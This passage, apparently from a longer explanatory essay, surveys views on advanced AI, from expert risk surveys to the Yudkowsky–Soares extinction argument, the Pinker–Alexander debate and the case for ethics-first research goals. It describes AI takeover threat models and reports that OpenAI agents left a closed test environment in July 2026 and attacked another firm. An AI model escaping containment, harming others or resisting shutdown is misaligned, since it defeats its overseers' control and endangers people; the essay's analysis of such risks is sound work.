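# Positions on advanced AI between optimism and pessimism, and the case for ethics-first research goals

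## The range of views on advanced AI and how to place a view on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating text, writing software or planning an experiment. People who study it disagree widely about where it will lead. In a utopian account, advanced AI, if built, will very probably bring vast and lasting benefit. In a dystopian account, the present course will very probably lead to lasting oppression or catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Many researchers, economists, philosophers and institutions take an intermediate position, that neither outcome is the default and the result depends largely on what people choose to do.

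Some people in the middle argue for ethics-first research goals because, if choices matter that much, the order in which researchers make them matters too. Under this approach, researchers first decide what good the work should do and what limits it must respect, then set a capability target that fits within those limits. For example, a hospital might start from "fewer missed cancers, and no use of records without consent" and only then work out how accurate a model it needs. A laboratory that starts from the most capable model it can train, and adds safeguards before release, is not following this approach.

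### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary widely. When the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, it defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI by that definition already exists and 3.9% thought that nobody can build it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a much more demanding definition, a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date for such a system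 as 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. People can therefore sincerely disagree about whether AGI is already here or 25 years away, partly because they define it differently.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Whether it would follow soon after AGI is a separate question. The 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* argues that progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level, because several obstacles would all have to prove insurmountable. Even if single models stopped improving, their owners could run very many of them together.

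Alignment can mean making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, or making it pursue what is good, and the two senses are easy to confuse. A surveillance system that works as a dictator intends is aligned only in the first sense.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists values from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks) through 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, also a pioneer of neural networks) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk), and notes that these people do not all mean the same thing by "doom". Recent estimates and surveys also differ in what they cover. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within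 the next decade above 10%. A Svenska Dagbladet survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* (2026), covered the period to 2050 and counted a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future as well as extinction. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026). Someone who gives 2% to extinction and another 20% to a permanent loss of control in which nobody is killed would answer 2% to a question about extinction alone and 22% to the Swedish newspaper's question.

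### Four questions inside one label

Calling a person an optimist or a pessimist about AI compresses the answers to four questions:

1. How capable will AI become, and when?
2. How good or bad will the outcome be?
3. How steerable is it, that is, how far can deliberate choices change the outcome?
4. What should people do about it?

How capable people expect AI to become doesn't determine whether they expect it to do good or harm. Someone who expects AI to level off soon sounds pessimistic to an investor but optimistic to a person who fears extinction. Utopians and dystopians usually agree that machines will become enormously powerful but disagree about what those machines would do. The next section covers their arguments.

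Experts who share a worry about AI can still disagree about how fast its capabilities will grow. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical than the staff of leading AI companies about explosive growth, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an ever faster rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study with a similar split. AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%.

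Beliefs about steerability best distinguish people who otherwise sound alike. Two people may both think catastrophe is likely if nothing changes, but one believes a treaty could prevent it and campaigns for one, while the other believes competition makes any treaty hopeless and builds a shelter. They would report the same view of capability and, if the question is loosely worded, a similar P(doom). People who believe AI can be steered may still disagree about the direction, the speed and who should do the steering.

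### Three published classifications

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), sorts people by when, if ever, they expect AI to reach the human level and whether they think that would be good. Digital utopians expect it fairly soon and welcome it. Techno-sceptics think it so distant that worrying now is pointless. Luddites are sure of a bad outcome and oppose the technology. Tegmark's own camp, the beneficial-AI movement, thinks that human-level AI may come this century and that work on safety now raises the chance of a good result. The belief that people can steer the outcome appears only as part of this last position, not as a separate criterion. A person who expects no AGI for a century but considerable harm from ordinary AI in the meantime also has no obvious place, because she shares the techno-sceptics' timeline but not their lack of worry.

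The same book lists twelve possible end states, among them an "egalitarian utopia", a "protector god" that intervenes only to avert disaster, and a "zookeeper" AI that keeps a few humans as specimens. The list is useful for asking people what they want, but it classifies futures rather than opinions. Two readers who both expect a benevolent machine dictatorship can disagree about whether to welcome it.

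Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, proposed a simpler division in his essay *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016). His "singularitarians" believe that some form of superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that the present generation must ensure it either never arrives or arrives in a benign form. His "AItheists" believe that true machine intelligence is impossible. Floridi thinks both camps are wrong and wants people to focus on the ordinary, unintelligent AI that is already changing how they live. The scheme works well as satire of a public quarrel, but it classifies people only by their views on AI's capability. It therefore groups those who hope for superintelligence with those who dread it, though they may disagree about almost every policy. It also has no name for Floridi's own intermediate position.

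Spyros Makridakis, a specialist in forecasting, divided views on AI into four groups in *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2017). Optimists foresee a near-utopia in which machines do the work. Pessimists foresee machines that take over the important decisions and reduce humans to a second-rate status. Pragmatists, the middle group, believe that regulation, open research and the use of AI to augment human abilities can control the dangers. Doubters do not think that AI will ever rival human intelligence. These groups can overlap because they are based on different questions. Optimists and pessimists are defined by the outcome they expect, doubters by how capable they think AI can become, and pragmatists by whether they think it can be steered. A researcher who thinks that disaster is likely on the current path, but that good regulation would prevent it, is both a pessimist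 and a pragmatist. Quite a few people in the field hold roughly that view.

A safer way to place a view is to ask for all four answers and leave blank any that the person has not given.

### Two people with the same P(doom)

Suppose that Anna and Ben each give 10% to catastrophe. If catastrophe does not happen, Anna expects modest gains: better software, slightly faster growth. Ben expects something near utopia. Let a world without advanced AI count as 0, catastrophe as −100, Anna's modest gains as +5 and Ben's near-utopia as +100. All these numbers are invented. The expected values are then:

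- Anna: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 5 = −5.5
- Ben: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 100 = +80

If the only choice were to build advanced AI now or never, Anna would refuse and Ben would go ahead. Their P(doom) is identical.

If the outcome is partly steerable, and a delay for safety research would halve the risk to 5%, Anna's total rises to −0.25 and Ben's to +90. Ben, whom most people would call the optimist, gains 10 points from the delay and Anna only 5.25, because a future without extinction is worth more to him. This assumes that near-utopia loses little value by arriving late, which Ben might dispute if he were old or ill. The results also depend on scoring extinction at −100. Someone who scores it at −1,000 gets −10 for Ben's original gamble and has reason to refuse it, even though the probabilities are the same.

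### Where surveyed experts stand

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

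These researchers gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. The median respondent gave the same estimate as Anna and Ben, so we can't tell from the figure which of them that respondent resembles. Individual respondents can also hold mixed views. In the previous round, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

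Respondents were split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, though 72% wanted more safety research. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals, so extinction is not what worries them most.

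The answers on timing are harder to interpret. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest. But when asked when machines could take over every occupation, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour, they gave an even chance by 2098. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. AI Impacts does not know why. Until the gap is explained, neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much weight as a date, though the shift between surveys probably reflects a change in opinion, since the wording stayed the same.

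The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a different population, a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their forecasts with the general public's (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In April and May 2026 it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this happening in 2030 or earlier, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date than experts for AGI, by the institute's demanding definition, at 2047 against 2050. But they had been the more cautious group in the pilot study on compressed progress, so neither group is consistently bolder. Questions like the eight-hour one are also useful because the forecasts can be checked within a few years.

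No such check exists for extinction, and critics of expert surveys disagree about which way the answers lean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are hopeful about their field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) made the opposite complaint about the 2023 round, after headlines had reported a median answer of 5% as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, omitting that the question also covered disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. With a 10% response rate, the answers could lean either way. The sample probably includes too few staff from frontier companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from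 which AI Impacts draws its names. The answers also predate July 2026, when, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) recounts, agents built by OpenAI left a closed test environment and attacked another firm.

Survey results on AI can depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. Among the practitioners in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the share was 33%. The public's shares in the two surveys were lower, at 17% and 10% respectively. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which people attending a Harvard talk on existential risk answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Their median answer before the talk fell in the band from 40% to 60%, but people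 who choose to attend such a talk are not a representative sample.

The Harvard questionnaire also specified, in a parenthesis, that AI development goes on "unimpeded". The original question leaves that open, so each respondent has to guess what governments and companies will do in the meantime, and the answer depends partly on that guess. Two researchers may both say 10%, one because she thinks the danger is small and the other because he thinks it is very large but expects the world to act in time.

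## The arguments at the two ends: abundance and extinction

The arguments for abundance and extinction both start from machines far more intelligent than people, then diverge. People in the middle tend to accept several steps of each argument and reject one.

### The argument for abundance

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the case most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made it more mildly in *The Gentle Singularity*. The singularity is a point at which machines exceed human abilities and progress becomes extremely fast. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with helping to popularise the word in 2005, when he predicted human-level AI by about 2029 and a merger of humans and computers by about 2045.

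Taken together, the two essays give an argument with four premises:

1. Intelligence and energy are what limit human progress.
2. AI will make intelligence abundant and very cheap.
3. Abundant intelligence brings growth, and growth solves people's problems.
4. Any delay therefore costs lives that AI would have saved.

Altman supports the second premise with feedback loops. AI already helps researchers build better AI, and if it lets them do ten years of research in one, the next improvement arrives sooner. Robots could create a similar loop for hardware, because once the first million can mine, drive trucks and run factories, they can build more robots, along with the chip plants and data centres that AI needs. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a second.

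The third premise relies on economic history. Andreessen points to the Green Revolution as the answer to starvation and to vaccines as the answer to pandemics, and he believes more technology can solve any material problem. To show that the gains spread through society, he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that a technology's creators keep only about 2% of the value it produces. The fourth premise is Andreessen's alone. He says that slowing AI is "a form of murder" if people die whom it would have saved.

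The force of the fourth premise depends on one's view of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. But if that year also lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would prevent more deaths in expectation than it allowed. For an AI that prevented 10 million deaths a year, the threshold would be 0.125 points. These calculations count only people alive now and treat every death alike. Even so, the premise is decisive only for someone who thinks that the risk is tiny or that delay wouldn't reduce it. Andreessen treats "existential risk" as one of several names for a long campaign to demoralise society about technology, so he presumably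 doesn't think the risk justifies a delay.

Andreessen denies being a utopian and says he believes in improvement at the margin. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagrees, and seems right. Andreessen expects the population to pass 50 billion and physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. He expects vast and lasting benefit unless somebody prevents it, which is a utopian view.

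### What technology will do and what it could do

In a 2022 analysis, the philosopher John Danaher defined techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He found strong forms of this view, which hold that technology will make things better, difficult to justify, partly because nobody can predict well how technologies will develop or what effects they will have. But he defended a modest form, which holds that technology can make things better if people act well.

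People between the two ends reject Andreessen's third premise, which depends on the strong view. They can agree that AI could cure diseases and still doubt that growth alone will deliver the cures to the people who need them. Vaccines eradicated smallpox only after governments ran a worldwide vaccination campaign. Nordhaus's 2% is an average over past inventions, and it doesn't show how the other 98% is divided between rich and poor.

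Andreessen also claims that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is worse at everything gains from trade, because the better party's time is limited. It implies that people will still have work to sell, but it doesn't guarantee how much they will be paid for it. If machines are plentiful and can do an hour of a person's work for 50 cents, few employers will pay that person much more than 50 cents an hour.

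He argues that people who want to steer technology don't know enough to do it. Knowledge of what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers, and markets use it, but central planners don't have it. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its risks are understood, for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. He thinks this may be the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. This is a serious argument against careless regulation, but a strange one for somebody who thinks technology can't be steered. In his own telling, deliberate choices held back a major technology for decades, which suggests that good choices might also have a large effect.

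Altman is closer to the modest view. He says that with abundant intelligence and energy people could in theory have anything else, provided there is "good governance". He wants researchers to solve alignment first, meaning a robust guarantee that AI acts on what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants superintelligence to become cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. Companies built those feeds in a free market and users kept coming back, so the example counts against Andreessen's third premise.

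Altman puts alignment before wide access, but he doesn't say that building superintelligence should wait for it. He describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the candour of Altman's essay but objected that it reassures readers when the default outcome is clearly not fine. Altman argues that society is resilient and will correct its mistakes as it goes. That is plausible for mistakes that leave people able to correct them, but the argument for extinction is about a mistake that would leave no one able to do so.

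### The argument for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky was once an optimist himself, as Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes. The argument has three premises:

1. Training does not fix an AI's goals precisely.
2. Most goals that an AI could end up with conflict with human survival.
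3. A superintelligence would win the conflict.

They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

The first premise is that developers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well in training, not by writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners without calories. The taste reliably led people to energy only in the environment where it evolved.

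The second premise does not require an AI to hate people. Singal mentions the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI with the harmless goal of making paperclips destroys humanity to make more of them. Almost any goal is easier for an AI to reach with more energy and material, which people also use, and harder to reach if it is switched off, which people can do.

Chess illustrates the third premise. A spectator can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but can safely predict that it will beat a human. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same would be true of a superintelligence acting in the world.

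The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the argument makes sense only if AI systems really want things, as conscious beings do. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of definition. They seem right about chess, where Stockfish blocks threats and takes pieces whether or not it feels anything. But Stockfish pursues its goal only on the board. The argument depends on systems that pursue goals just as persistently in the open world, and researchers can test whether training produces such systems without settling what consciousness is.

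The first premise has the best evidence, since OpenAI's developers did not intend anything like their agents' attack on another firm in July 2026. The second, about "most goals", is harder to support because training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible ones. Developers train AI on human writing and correct it with human feedback, which makes some goals far more likely than others. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that even a system pursuing something close to human welfare might, with enough power, bring about a world with no people in it, much as the sweetener tastes good but provides no nourishment. The disagreement is therefore partly about how close to human welfare an AI's goals must be to avoid that outcome, which nobody has measured.

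People between the ends most often reject the third premise, at least in the sudden form the argument needs. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) expects AI to improve more slowly and unevenly, and to change society more gradually, than people who predict imminent superintelligence do. If he's right, people would meet many weaker and partly flawed systems before an unbeatable one, and could learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that lessons from systems too weak to win may not apply to one that can.

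Optimists reject the third premise for a different reason. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed the AI commentator Prakash Narayanan, who expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and still puts extinction by 2050 at "literally zero". Narayanan thinks that many AI systems and many owners will hold each other in check, and that somebody has to pay for every data centre. This is a reason to doubt that one system will take over, but a poor reason to put the risk of extinction at zero, because many competing systems could also crowd people out. Narayanan himself gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human will have replaced their body with a silicon one.

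Yudkowsky and Soares aren't fatalists, because their conclusion is conditional. They think people can still prevent the outcome by not building superintelligence, and they want an international ban. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the idea, quotes the proposal that a coalition destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. Such a drastic proposal makes sense only if all three premises are very probably true.

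### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined to debate on stage because he thinks such events reward clever put-downs and reduce complex issues to two sides. He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander answered on his blog, and in November Pinker replied at much greater length.

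Pinker had criticized such scenarios in general three years earlier. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes, he said that people who worry about AI and extinction build long chains of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. He has a point about the arithmetic. Extinction by this route requires four steps, because somebody has to build a superintelligence and all three premises have to hold. If each step has a two-in-three chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of extinction is (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, or about 20%. It is about 6% if each step has a one-in-two chance, and about 81% if each has a 95% chance. To be more than 95% sure of extinction, as Yudkowsky is, a person has to be almost 99% sure of every step.

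Alexander's estimate of between one in five and one in three, as reported by Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, therefore doesn't require him to be very confident about any single step. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange, Pinker called such numbers "moods with decimal points". That may be a fair criticism of their precision. But a chain of four uncertain steps gives a negligible probability only if at least one step is very unlikely, so Pinker has to say which step fails as well as object to the chain.

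His main candidate is the idea of intelligence behind the third premise. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Pinker made a similar argument in an earlier exchange, which Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* after Hanania's own article on the diminishing returns to intelligence.

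Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later versions will be even more intelligent, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. Studies of rats, primates and birds have found something similar. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine can be larger than a human because "large" could mean tall, heavy or wide, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

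Alexander also thinks Pinker's record of predictions weakens his case. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at sums as simple as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 soon solved them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

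Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI can be more intelligent than people in a useful sense. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. A shared factor in test scores shows that abilities rise together on tests, but even a brilliant system would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. That would slow down new medicine, and probably new weapons too, making a sudden victory by AI less likely in such fields. The need for experiments offers less protection where the relevant knowledge is already written down or where an experiment takes seconds, as it often does in computer hacking.

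Pinker's other objection concerns motives. IT之家 reports his view that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. Evolution gave primates that desire, and engineers don't have to build it into a machine. This counters stories in which AI turns on people out of ambition, but it doesn't refute the second premise, which requires only that people be in the way of some other goal the system has. A better criticism is that the paperclip maximiser pursues one goal without limit, and developers may never build such a system. This part of the dispute depends on whether training produces one by accident.

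The two men also disagree about physical dependence. Robbins reports that Pinker sees AI's need for chips and electricity that people supply as a safeguard against catastrophe, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Pinker's point holds for today's systems, but Altman's forecast of abundance gives the pessimists some support. If robots come to mine the minerals, run the factories and build the data centres, as he hopes, AI will no longer depend on people for any of these things, and people will have given up that safeguard because it was profitable to do so.

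Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, liability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Robbins adds that both men favour regulation. Pinker's safeguards would be useful if Alexander were right, but they probably wouldn't be sufficient, because no one could hold companies liable after human extinction.

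Rejecting the extinction argument doesn't commit a person to a relaxed policy either. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI governance, told the host of Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he supports a pause. He worries less about extinction by rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI and a public that has grown feeble. He would even like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he fears those creators and sees a superintelligence that obeys them as part of the danger.

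### Whether both arguments overrate the technology

Other critics think both ends exaggerate what AI can do. The linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them, argues that enthusiasts and prophets of doom both make AI products sound immensely powerful, and that both can distract from the harm that ordinary AI already does. Cory Doctorow, who posts as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), writes in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so. He calls worry about intelligent AI at best a distraction and at worst "a cynical marketing ploy".

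The marketing charge may be true of some companies, but that wouldn't make their forecasts wrong. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, since they want governments to ban the product. The distraction charge is stronger, because attention is limited and a person can be right about a distant danger while neglecting a present one. But it is a claim about priorities and would hold even if AI turned out to be very powerful.

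The claim that AI isn't very capable has held up worst. Williams, himself sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, lists advances from 2026 alone. AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams says others have independently verified. The length of software task that the best systems complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Calling these systems parrots might accurately describe how they produce words, but it is a poor way to judge what they can do. The chess program Stockfish beats grandmasters without understanding chess as they do.

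Sceptics have also made some wrong forecasts. Williams notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached one in July 2025. People who expected rapid progress deserve credit for that. But their record in forecasting capability lends little support to Andreessen's claim that growth will solve people's problems, or to the claim that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human survival, because no mathematics competition tests either claim.

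A weaker version of Bender's objection still holds, because computers can check answers quickly in software and mathematics, while the arguments for abundance and extinction both depend on AI doing at least as well where checking is slow and other people resist. Williams argues that claims about the largest and fastest change in human history also need unusually strong evidence. But he admits that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, and that the best of them count only against the speed and scale of the predicted change, not its direction. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the people they call crazy might be right, and that collective decisions should give this possibility heavy weight.

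## The argument for setting ethical goals before the technology is finished

Nobody can yet show whether AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology or transform everything, so people have to make decisions that allow for both. The general argument for ethics-first research goals is a proposal for doing that. It has four premises:

1. People can steer, at least partly, what AI does to the world.
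2. Steering gets harder as the technology matures.
3. Research goals already express values, even if nobody states them.
4. Some goals are worth having under every serious forecast.

If all four claims are true, researchers should set ethical goals before capability targets. If nobody could steer the technology, stating goals would be pointless. If steering stayed easy, researchers could wait until they knew more. If goals could be free of values, they could build the technology first and leave the ethics to its users. And if no goal were worth having under every forecast, people would first have to settle the disagreement between Pinker and Alexander, which might take longer than building the technology.

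### Steering a technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, defends the first premise in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying technology by even a decade can be very harmful. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that the profit motive alone doesn't lead to good directions. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. London's air is far cleaner than during the Great Smog of 1952 because people worked to clean it. Solar panels improved so much because concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research.

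These examples are good evidence against the view that technology follows a fixed course, but weaker evidence about AI. The Montreal Protocol restricted a small group of chemicals made by relatively few firms. In all three cases, people could watch the harm build up for decades and still reverse it, whereas the argument that AI could cause human extinction concerns a harm that nobody could reverse.

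Nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison, because rivals also fear falling behind in developing them. Stix and Maas (2021) recount in *Bridging the Gap* that the Baruch Plan of 1946, an early attempt at international control, failed. A later group of scientists opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, agreed on concrete goals, and built links with American officials and Soviet colleagues. Their work helped make possible the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted 30 years until the United States withdrew in 2002.

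The premise requires only that people can steer technology to some extent. Buterin thinks that holding a technology back can work for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but not forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead. The main doubt about AI is whether competition will keep people from acting on good intentions. The 2026 calls from inside AI companies to pace development make that doubt more pressing.

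### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem behind the second premise in 1980. People can easily change a technology early on, when they don't yet know what its effects will be, but by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. For example, a hospital can easily ask for a different AI system before it buys one. Five years later, the hospital knows which patients the system fails, but replacing it would disrupt every ward because the staff have rebuilt their routines around it.

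Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, treat the dilemma as one cause of the "pacing problem", the tendency of governance to fall behind technology. Other causes they list are that developers know more than regulators and can pay higher salaries, and that firms lobby to keep existing rules that benefit them. If AI speeds up science in general, regulators will fall behind on other technologies as well.

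Ideas can also become hard to change. Stix and Maas argued in 2021 that AI policy was still young enough for people to choose how to frame its problems, but that public perceptions and commercial interests would soon make it rigid. They already saw discussion shifting towards talk of an arms race.

The dilemma is a reason to act early, but also a reason to wait, since people know least at the start. A Californian bill, SB-1047, illustrates the risk of acting on early knowledge. It would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin points out in *d/acc* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for $6 million, while other developers were shifting their spending from training to running models. He thinks the bill was too closely fitted to the technology of its time.

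Steering can also get easier, at least for a time, when a visible failure moves politicians who have ignored years of warnings. Stix and Maas mention the backlash against discriminatory algorithms in Britain's visa process. The second premise therefore holds as a tendency, with exceptions, and it supports early goals only if they don't rely on a detailed guess about the technology. The $100 million threshold, which relied on such a guess, looked fragile within a year. A goal such as "no use of records without consent" would have made sense to a hospital in 1990 and will make sense whatever replaces today's models.

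### Values in research goals

A court that wants help with bail decisions might ask developers for a program that predicts whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. By choosing this target, the court has already decided to leave out other things a judge would consider, such as how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's children. It has made that decision even though the target looks purely technical and the developers can measure how well they meet it.

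The bail example comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), where Tasioulas argues that choices about AI make sense only as attempts to serve some value, such as knowledge, health, justice or security. He makes the same point about Kate Crawford, a critic of AI ethics who wants people to focus less on ethics and more on power. She judges power by equality, justice and democracy, which he argues are either ethical values themselves or need an ethical defence.

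Tasioulas suspects that many leading figures in AI, because they are used to optimising, assume that the right action is whatever best satisfies people's preferences overall. He objects that under this contested moral theory, if enough spectators in a Roman arena want to see a few Christians eaten by lions, their combined preferences could outweigh the victims' wish to live. He thinks governments make a similar assumption when they judge a technology by its effect on GDP and overlook goods that markets provide badly, such as access to justice.

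The third premise is easiest to defend for applied work like the bail program and hardest for general research. A mathematician who proves a theorem about learning algorithms hasn't taken sides on bail. A laboratory that aims for the most capable general system falls in between. It has decided that more capability is worth having before anyone has said what it is for, which is a value judgement, though a limited one. The proposal to drop AGI as a research goal draws on evidence about the values stated in machine-learning papers.

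Even where the premise holds, it shows only that values are present. A company can publish good aims and then train the same model it would have trained anyway. Still, publishing the aims lets outsiders compare them with what the company does.

### The near-term and long-term camps

The fourth premise looks doubtful at first, because people who work on AI ethics have long seemed to fall into two camps. The "near-term" camp studies problems such as biased algorithms and lost privacy. The "long-term" camp studies superintelligence and often considers it far more important than the other problems. If the two camps need entirely different things from AI research, few goals will suit both.

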